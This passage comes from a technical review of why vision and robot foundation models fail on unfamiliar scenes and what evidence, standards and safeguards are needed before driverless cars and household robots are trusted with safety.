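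They counted objects rather than situations, so a concept such as "lorry" may appear millions of times in a dataset that contains no lorry parked across both lanes. Nobody has shown that the same curve holds for driving or robot actions.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP's good results on sketches and unusual photographs were a main reason to expect foundation models to cope with new scenes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of these results: the size of the training set, its variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

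More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers measured effective robustness:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here β is the accuracy on the shifted images expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If such models typically score 14% on sketches and a new model scores 45%, its effective robustness is 31 points.

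Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same images with either the text or the labels. Training with the text gave no extra robustness. They also trained a SimCLR encoder without captions on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr photographs, then fine-tuned it with crude labels made by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Contrastive encoders pretrained only on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the greater variety of the Flickr images.

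Varied training data could have helped CLIP in two ways, however. It might have taught CLIP general features, or it might have included the kinds of image that were supposedly unfamiliar. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed 8.3 million images from CLIP's training data that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ImageNet model with the same general accuracy would normally score about 14%. This seemed to show that CLIP does generalise.

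*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, identified a flaw in that experiment. Removing near-copies of the test sketches had left at least 11 million other sketches, paintings and graphics in the training data. The group built a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million images, almost all photographs. CLIP trained on this set averaged 17.8% accuracy on renditions. Replacing 16 million of the photographs with renditions raised that average to 42.1% and changed accuracy on photographs by only about one point. The disadvantage of training on photographs alone was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing styles.

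This is the best evidence that CLIP's performance on "unfamiliar" images came largely from familiar ones. It doesn't mean that CLIP can't generalise at all. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mixture of styles more closely and measured accuracy on a fixed set of sketch categories:

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
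| --- | --- |
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of unrelated categories | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between having no sketches and having the right ones. Adding sketches of only some of the possible answers then made the model slightly worse, possibly because it had learned that any sketch must belong to a category that had appeared as sketches in training. Adding sketches of things outside the possible answers avoided this problem and helped. Partial coverage can therefore create a new shortcut. For example, if all of a company's night recordings came from motorways, its model might learn to treat every dark road as a motorway.

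Researchers still disagree about whether captions add anything. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP consistently did better than supervised classifiers trained on comparable mixtures, and suggest that its richer captions may be the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a language model to guide the training of supervised networks, which raised accuracy on artistic renditions from 10.6% to 15.0%. But accuracy on ordinary test images rose by a similar amount or more, so this may not count as effective robustness. *Perception Encoder* (2025) also credits training technique. One change to how its network encodes the position of each patch added 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.9 points across a set of robustness tests. These gains are small compared with the 24-point difference that the renditions made.

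### How fine-tuning damages good features

Even an encoder with good features can lose some of them during adaptation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens using a simple linear model, and a two-input version is enough to follow the argument.

Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 2y. The model computes

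$$\hat{a} = v\,(b_1 x + b_2 y)$$

where pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal. Only the multiplier v, which starts at 0, still has to be learned. But in the fine-tuning data, y happens to be 0 every time.

If the developer freezes the features and trains only v, v rises to 2 and the model is right everywhere. If the developer trains everything at once in very small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2 and the training error is zero, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. But b₂ is still 1, because examples with y = 0 cannot change it. For a case with x = 0 and y = 1, the model therefore answers 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning has changed the features for familiar inputs but not those for unfamiliar inputs, so no single value of v is right for both.

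Kumar and colleagues found this pattern in real networks with encoders pretrained by CLIP and contrastive methods. The table shows average accuracy on the familiar test sets and on ten shifted ones.

| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train only a linear classifier | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the classifier first, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

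The small example shows why the two-step method works. If v is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, there is no error left to correct, so the features do not change. In one of the real tests, this method changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early was not enough to match a linear classifier. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose when to stop, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, while a linear classifier chosen in the same way reached 67.1%.

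Fine-tuning does harm mainly when the pretrained features are good and the new images are very different from the training data. When the encoder was weaker, fine-tuning beat the linear classifier on shifted images by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on a test set that closely resembled the training data. Lowe and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since fine-tuning helped their self-supervised encoders on images similar to ImageNet and hurt them on images very different from it.

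Other remedies are to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, or to train only a small number of added parameters. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a driving planner fine-tuned in the second way, with 89,472 trainable parameters and recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. The planner reportedly transferred to Singapore, but only in an open-loop test.

Kumar and colleagues studied image classification, where a linear classifier is often good enough. It isn't enough for a robot, which has to learn whole movements. Developers could still train the action part first and unfreeze the encoder afterwards, but that protects only the encoder. The robot arm would not have learned to look for the can, because the can had always stood in the same place during training.

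### Many solutions that fit the same data

The can and the two street maps are examples of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Those models can behave very differently on unfamiliar data, and the developer can't tell from the held-out results which one they have.

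Nothing about this is special to self-supervision. Training of almost any kind minimises an average loss of the form

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,\ell(f(x),\,t(x))\,]$$

where D is the training distribution and t(x) is the target for input x. The target can be a human label, a hidden patch, the next word or an expert's steering angle. If two models f and g give the same output for every input that D contains, then L(f) = L(g), whatever the target is. The loss says nothing about how they differ on other inputs. The network's architecture and the training algorithm settle which solution emerges, and they may favour a simple one, such as a digit over a photograph.

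Supervised learning can leave more room for shortcuts than self-supervised learning. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and a model that finds any cue predicting the label can ignore the rest of the image. Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder ignored the photographs for this reason. Reconstructing hundreds of hidden patches requires much more information. Contrastive learning lies between the two, since an encoder needs to learn only enough to tell the photographs in a batch apart.

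Imitation learning has the same weakness. A recorded action, like a label, is a brief target that many different reasons could explain. An expert who slows down near roadworks might be responding to the sign, the cones or the narrow lane. The model's own actions also lead it into situations that the expert never recorded, where those reasons would produce different actions.

Extra data helps only if it includes cases where the competing solutions behave differently, such as demonstrations with the can in a new place. Underspecification therefore explains why more varied data helped in so many of the seven cases when simply adding more data did not.

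### Where the cases disagree

The experimental results conflict on whether developers should freeze the encoder. When a planner moved from Boston to Singapore, fine-tuning an I-JEPA encoder pretrained on general photographs gave a smaller error than freezing it, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues' theory would suggest. When the planner moved from Singapore to Boston, freezing was far better. Chance may explain some of the difference, but a developer could not safely choose either approach for a new planner without testing it.

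The cases also differ in whether perception was the problem. Better pretraining might help a contrastive encoder that fails to capture a small digit beside a large one, but not PlanT 2.0, which failed despite receiving the true position of every object.

The household version of π0.5 had almost no generalisation gap in new homes, while the version fine-tuned on LIBERO usually failed after someone swapped two objects. Both began with broad pretraining, but the household version then learned from many homes and the LIBERO version from nearly identical demonstrations. The tests differ in many other ways, but the results suggest that fine-tuning on narrow data can undo much of the benefit of broad pretraining.

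### Whether scale and variety will close the gap

Household robots give the strongest reason for optimism, because recordings of people helped one robot so much in homes it had never entered. Models also don't always need examples of a new scene to handle it. The driving model trained to escape near-collisions also learned to stop at fully blocked roads, which its training routes did not include. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them when it had trained on more photographs. Larger models also seem to cope better with rare concepts. Among the high-capacity CLIP models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rarest concepts, so the gap between the two narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

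Developers can also collect missing data once they know what is missing. *Dash2Sim* found that a vision-language-action model planned poorly around roadworks until the researchers fine-tuned it on recordings of them, and even recordings from a single city helped.

The first argument against relying on more data is that rare examples are hard to collect. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in data, the improvements that matter most for safety require the most data. Web images are plentiful, but robot demonstrations and recordings of dangerous driving are not. More of the wrong data may not help at all. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, extra simulated practice in Boston soon stopped improving a planner's driving in Singapore, while practice on Singapore's own map helped much more. Similarly, *SEEC* (2026) found that encoders pretrained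 on photographs of the area around the eye located its features in a new dataset better than DINOv2, which had trained on a far larger general collection.

Rare hazards can also be common when taken together. Imagine 10,000 kinds of hazard, each of which a car meets once in 100 million miles on average. The car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles. After a fleet has recorded N miles, the expected share of kinds that it has never met is

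$$e^{-N/100{,}000{,}000}$$

which is 37% after 100 million miles and 5% after 300 million. That looks like good news for scale. But real hazards are not equally rare, and the rarest would take far longer to appear. By 300 million miles, the fleet would also have only about three examples of a typical kind, which is very little to learn from if each kind needs its own response.

How much more training will help depends on how well a model can apply a response learned from one hazard to others. If it can learn to stop whenever something blocks the way, whether a hay bale, a lorry or a painted wall, developers only need training data varied enough to teach that rule. If it needs separate examples of each hazard, no fleet is large enough to collect them. The near-collision training suggests that a model can learn a general rule, but the model trained this way still failed on 37% of the changed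 routes. Greater scale and variety will probably keep reducing these failures, fastest for new places and ordinary objects, and slowest for rare events that call for an action seldom seen in training.

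## What must be shown before such a model is trusted with safety

Better training will probably not remove the rarest failures soon, so someone has to decide whether a car or robot that still has them is safe enough to use. Engineers usually base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes, and its evidence is 1,000 simulated closures that the software handled correctly. The company must also give reasons to believe that the simulated cones look enough like real ones, that the 1,000 closures resemble those the cars will meet, and that the cars run the same software version. A critic can accept the test result and still reject the claim by casting doubt on any of these points. With a foundation model, the resemblance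 between test and road is often the least certain of them, because the model may compute quite different features for two closures that look alike to an engineer.

### Known and unknown hazards

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. But a car can drive into hay bales with every part working as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards of this kind, where the design itself isn't good enough. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

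| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known to the developers | Following a car in light traffic | A flooded road, after one car has driven into the water |
| Unknown to the developers | An odd sight that the car would handle well | A closure marked in a way that nobody has tested |

Developers have to shrink both hazardous groups. They fix or avoid the known hazards, and they search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a target they have set and justified. Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, so developers must estimate their risk indirectly, from how often testing still finds something new.

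"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, even if the training data contain examples. An encoder may have trained on thousands of pictures of floods without anyone having checked what the car does when it reaches one.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry standards focus on specifically identified hazards and still assume that a human supervises the vehicle. Without a driver, nobody in the car can deal with a hazard the engineers did not list.

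Two other documents deal more directly with learned models. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, treats a dataset as a safety-related product. Developers specify what the data must contain, check the data for gaps and errors, and keep monitoring the system after release. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. The developer must argue that training and testing cover the operational design domain and, once the cars are on the road, track indicators that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the company in the example, one indicator might be how many closed lanes its cars enter per 1,000 closures they encounter.

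None of the three offers a ready method for approving a pretrained model whose training data the carmaker can't inspect. A carmaker can document its own driving recordings, but for a downloaded encoder it may have only a short description of the pretraining images. It then has to rely on tests of the finished vehicle, without knowing whether the test scenes were new to the encoder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed CLIP's training images to show that supposedly unfamiliar sketches were familiar to it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of rare cases from training data as a root cause of failed safety validation, and a carmaker without access to the data can't look for such gaps before testing.

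### The law in December 2026

These standards are voluntary. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, in two parallel texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, test methods proven to be credible, continuous monitoring after launch and a data recorder in each vehicle. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes and a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks.

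Neither text yet binds a manufacturer by itself. One is a technical regulation that each country has to put into effect through its own process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The other, Regulation 185, will let countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

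An automated driving system must reach at least the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That could mean having a better crash rate than such a driver, or doing what such a driver would do in each situation, such as at a closed lane. A proposed text for GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose and explain their approach, without presuming that any one is better. It also describes the standard as technology-neutral, so a pretrained model faces the same test as hand-written code.

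The EU has had its own approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022, at first only for small series. The European Commission (2024) planned to extend it gradually to large series, starting with automated parking. For driver assistance, under rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, a driver may disengage only if the system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of closed training data, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But it is unclear whether this requirement applies to an image encoder such as DINOv3, and a summary wouldn't show how many blocked roads the data contain.

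Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has no separate test for pretrained models. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve driving software before its release. NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate and press for a recall, mostly after something has gone wrong. It asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation, partly to help it decide whether to act domestically (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*). California requires permits for driverless cars, and its DMV can restrict their operation, as when it barred Waymo from freeways. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to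 issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Neither system requires companies to disclose their pretraining data.

Aviation is stricter. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers systems that assist or work alongside a human, but not systems that act alone. An applicant must define the learned component's operating conditions and show that its data are complete and representative of them. Before building on an existing model, the applicant must also check that the model's intended behaviour and operating conditions match the new use. These requirements would be hard to meet with an encoder whose web training images were not recorded.

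The numerical targets differ too. For large airliners, the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below about one in a billion per flight hour. American driving causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, which at 30 mph is about 300 times the airliner limit per hour. The comparison is loose, because the airliner limit applies to each type of failure separately and one crash can kill hundreds of people.

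### How many miles a clean record needs

No manufacturer could demonstrate the airliner target by flying, and the arithmetic is nearly as discouraging for cars. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

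Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. With one death, it takes about 474 million. Even if nobody had died, Waymo's 170 million miles could only have shown a rate below 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked through this problem in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They took the American rates for 2013 as benchmarks and asked how many miles a test fleet would need:

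| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the benchmark, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

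In the last row, the test must detect a real 20% improvement four times out of five. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

A good car can easily fail the test in the first row, even though that test looks easier. A car 20% safer than the average driver has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as the average driver has a 74% chance. The test would therefore reject many cars that would save lives, so developers have to use more common events as evidence. Injuries accumulate fast enough to be useful, which is why Waymo's comparisons of serious injuries are stronger evidence than its record on deaths.

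Evidence of a car's safety can also come from sources other than the miles it has driven. A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage, whereas nobody would build one without other reasons for confidence. As an invented example, suppose engineers think a car has either 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles or, because of a hidden flaw, 2. Driving 100 million miles without a death would reduce a 10% initial suspicion of the flaw to 1.6%, but a 50% suspicion only to 13%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the conclusion depends so heavily on how confident people were before the driving began.

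### Why old miles lose value

The formula holds only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, then its developers retrain the model and it drives another million, also without a death. If the retraining changed nothing important, all 101 million miles count and the upper bound is about 3 deaths per 100 million miles. If the new model is in effect a different driver, only the last million count and the bound is about 300 deaths per 100 million miles. The mileage doesn't show which bound is right. Choosing between them requires an argument about what the retraining changed, which is hard to make for a large network because training on one kind of scene can alter behaviour in another. Waymo's school-bus trouble began when a change to prediction interfered with a feature for clearing the road.

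Moving to a new city similarly weakens the old driving record. Miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence about scenes the two cities share, but they include no trials of scenes Phoenix lacks.

Rare scenes with many variants make matters worse. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise equally often, and lets a fleet drive a billion test miles in each:

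| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in testing | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every known kind is fixed | Very many | 1.01 million |

In the second world, perfectly fixing every failure found in a billion miles of testing improves safety by 1%. Koopman calls this distribution of hazards heavy-tailed and doubts that a company can make its vehicles safe by driving them and fixing each failure. Whether real roads resemble the second world depends partly on how well the model can apply a response learned from one hazard to others.

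Repairs may not be perfect either. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses, which reportedly failed. Koopman speculates that training a model end to end, from sensor input to driving action, makes it harder to find the data that will correct an unwanted behavior.

Familiar objects can also combine into a scene that needs a different response. In another of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is instead a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

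The number of trials needed grows quickly as conditions combine. If lane closures differ in six respects, such as lighting and the type of marker, with five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 versions. By the same 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% for each version takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 4.7 million in all. A simulator could run that many, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator's cones and lighting are realistic.

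Testers can spend their effort more wisely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing may use up almost its whole budget on safe cases. The alternative is to stage the dangerous scenes often and then weight the results by how rarely they occur. If scene type i occurs p times per mile and the car mishandles a share f of those encounters, the rate of mishandled scenes per mile is

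$$R = \sum_i p_i f_i$$

If a car meets a closure every 1,000 miles and mishandles 2% of them, ordinary driving would take about a million miles to produce 20 failures, while staged tests would take about 1,000 closures. But the risk estimate adds up only the listed types of scene, so it omits the risk from the unknown hazards described in ISO 21448.

### What each safeguard covers

Since tests can't find every hazard, developers also limit what happens when the model is wrong. The simplest way is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is allowed to drive. This works for unfamiliar conditions that can be predicted from the place, season or weather forecast, such as snow or unfamiliar road layouts, but it means the company can offer fewer trips. Someone also has to notice when conditions have left the domain. Koopman (2024) lists enforcing such limits among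 the jobs that nobody does once there is no human driver.

Independent sensors help most with changes in appearance, such as glare or darkness. They add expense and maintenance, and their benefit is easy to overestimate. If a camera system and a LiDAR system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a million. If the LiDAR also misses 5% of the obstacles the camera misses, together they miss one in 20,000, or 50 times as many. Two learned detectors trained on the same recordings may well share failures. A second sensor also doesn't give the planner new actions. The Fail2Drive model, for example, drove into a wall despite having LiDAR.

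A safety layer checks the model's actions directly. In Koopman's 2018 version, a simple "checker" blocks any action outside a safe range, so nobody has to trust the complicated "doer" that proposes the actions. Engineers can verify the checker by conventional methods. It can catch mistakes involving new actions and new layouts, whatever their cause, as long as somebody has written the right rule and the checker has the obstacles' correct positions. Koopman left perception as an open problem.

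Even a rule that mathematicians can prove has a price. One such rule keeps the car far enough behind the next one that it can stop in time. In a simplified version, two cars travel at speed v, the rear car reacts after a time ρ, and the safe gap is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

where b is each car's braking deceleration. At 90 km/h with a half-second reaction, the gap is 12.5 metres if both cars brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car can count on only 4 m/s² because its tyres may be worn or its patch of road icy, the gap grows to about 52 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers will fill it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that allowing for the worst case can make a car much more restricted, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible.

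Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, built a safety layer for robot arms. It changes the model's proposed action a into

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}} + a_{\text{err}} + B\,a$$

The matrix B adjusts the proposed movement so that it stays within the allowed space. The first term compensates for motion that the arm would make anyway, and the second pushes the arm back if something has knocked it past the limit. The layer can update about 60 times a second, while the model supplies actions about 15 times a second.

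The researchers tested the layer on π0, which they had fine-tuned to put fruit and balls into a box. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, the arm avoided these collisions and succeeded about as often on average, though less often on the hardest task. Successful attempts took an average of 25 seconds, up from 23. The guarantee holds only for constraints that the layer is given, and the researchers themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles. The layer also wouldn't stop an arm from gently picking up the wrong object. It would still be a large improvement for a household robot like π0.5, which has no separate collision check.

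### Stopping, asking and starting small

When the car can't continue safely, it can make a safe stop. This works for any kind of novelty, provided the system detects it. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the UN rules require a car to bring itself to a controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition, if it needs a person to take over and nobody responds.

But a stationary car in traffic is a hazard too. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes a June 2022 crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped suddenly during a left turn, to faulty software. In October 2023, another Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about six metres while trying to pull over. Robotaxis that stop in a lane can also block fire engines.

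Whether the system should stop at an alarm depends on how often alarms are right. Suppose mishandling a scene does 20 times as much expected harm as stopping. Stopping then makes sense only if the chance of mishandling is above 5%. In the earlier example, where the monitor had a 5% false alarm rate, only one alarm in 22 (4.5%) was real, so stopping at every alarm would do more harm than good. Slowing down first does less harm than stopping and gives the system time to check the scene again.

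A stopped car can request help from a remote assistant. People are good at working out unusual scenes, so this helps most when familiar objects call for an unfamiliar action. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases* that it works only if the car can detect when it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve it, and rarely makes mistakes. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds. Assistants cost money, and demand for them can surge. If each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help every five hours, ten assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes all 3,000 cars need that minute of help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 300 assistants.

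Staged release limits the harm from faults that the other safeguards miss. Imagine a fault that injures someone once every 100,000 miles, in cars that each drive 200 miles a day. If the company needs a week to find and stop it, the expected number of injuries in that time is 42 for a fleet of 3,000 and 0.14 for a fleet of ten. But the small fleet would take about 50 days on average to reveal the fault. A fleet that small can't reveal the rarest hazards, which appear only as the fleet grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilots for this reason, together with regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

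### A better average or proof for each scene

Even with every safeguard, a robotaxi will mishandle some scenes, and people disagree about what a company should have to prove before it may operate. The case for judging robotaxis by their average safety starts with the deaths that delay would cause. If a fleet would drive a billion miles a year with half the human death rate, each year of waiting means about five more deaths. Those victims are as real as the people a robotaxi kills, though nobody can name them. Kalra and Paddock also warn that failing to recognise a safer car needlessly prolongs the risks from human drivers. And human drivers don't have to prove they can handle every kind of closed lane before getting a licence.

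In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses a thought experiment to argue against judging safety by the average. Robotaxis replace all human drivers in the United States and cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman argues that few people would accept this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. A robotaxi may also benefit its passengers while endangering other people, such as road workers behind a row of cones.

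The comparison with licensed drivers is also weaker than it looks. Society tolerates risky 18-year-old drivers partly because they are a small share of all drivers and improve with age. Koopman asks what would happen if every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old. Similarly, thousands of cars in a robotaxi fleet may repeat the same fault on the same day.

Demanding proof for every scene is an equally serious mistake, because nobody can list the unknown hazards. Applied strictly, the demand would keep every driverless car off the road forever, however many lives those cars could save. Regulators can reasonably require such proof only for known, serious hazards, such as school buses and closed lanes. For other hazards, a company can show only that its safeguards work on surprises its engineers did not design them for.

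Koopman proposes treating average safety as one requirement among several. A robotaxi would have to be no more dangerous overall than comparable human drivers, and also avoid shifting risk onto a vulnerable group, obey traffic law except with good reason, and have no unresolved safety defects. Doing very well on one requirement wouldn't make up for failing another. This standard is harder to meet than a good crash rate alone but is still achievable. A car that saves many lives could fail on a single requirement, but regulators can limit this drawback by restricting the car only in the scenes where it fails, as California did with freeways.

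The argument from averages is weak for household robots, because people rarely get hurt folding their own towels, whereas driving is so dangerous that a machine can save many lives by doing it better. There is also little evidence to average. Figure's 420 trials lasted at most about 72 hours in total, so even if nobody was hurt, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above one every 24 hours. The maker has to base its safety case mainly on limits that hold whatever the model does, such as limits on the arm's force and speed near a person.
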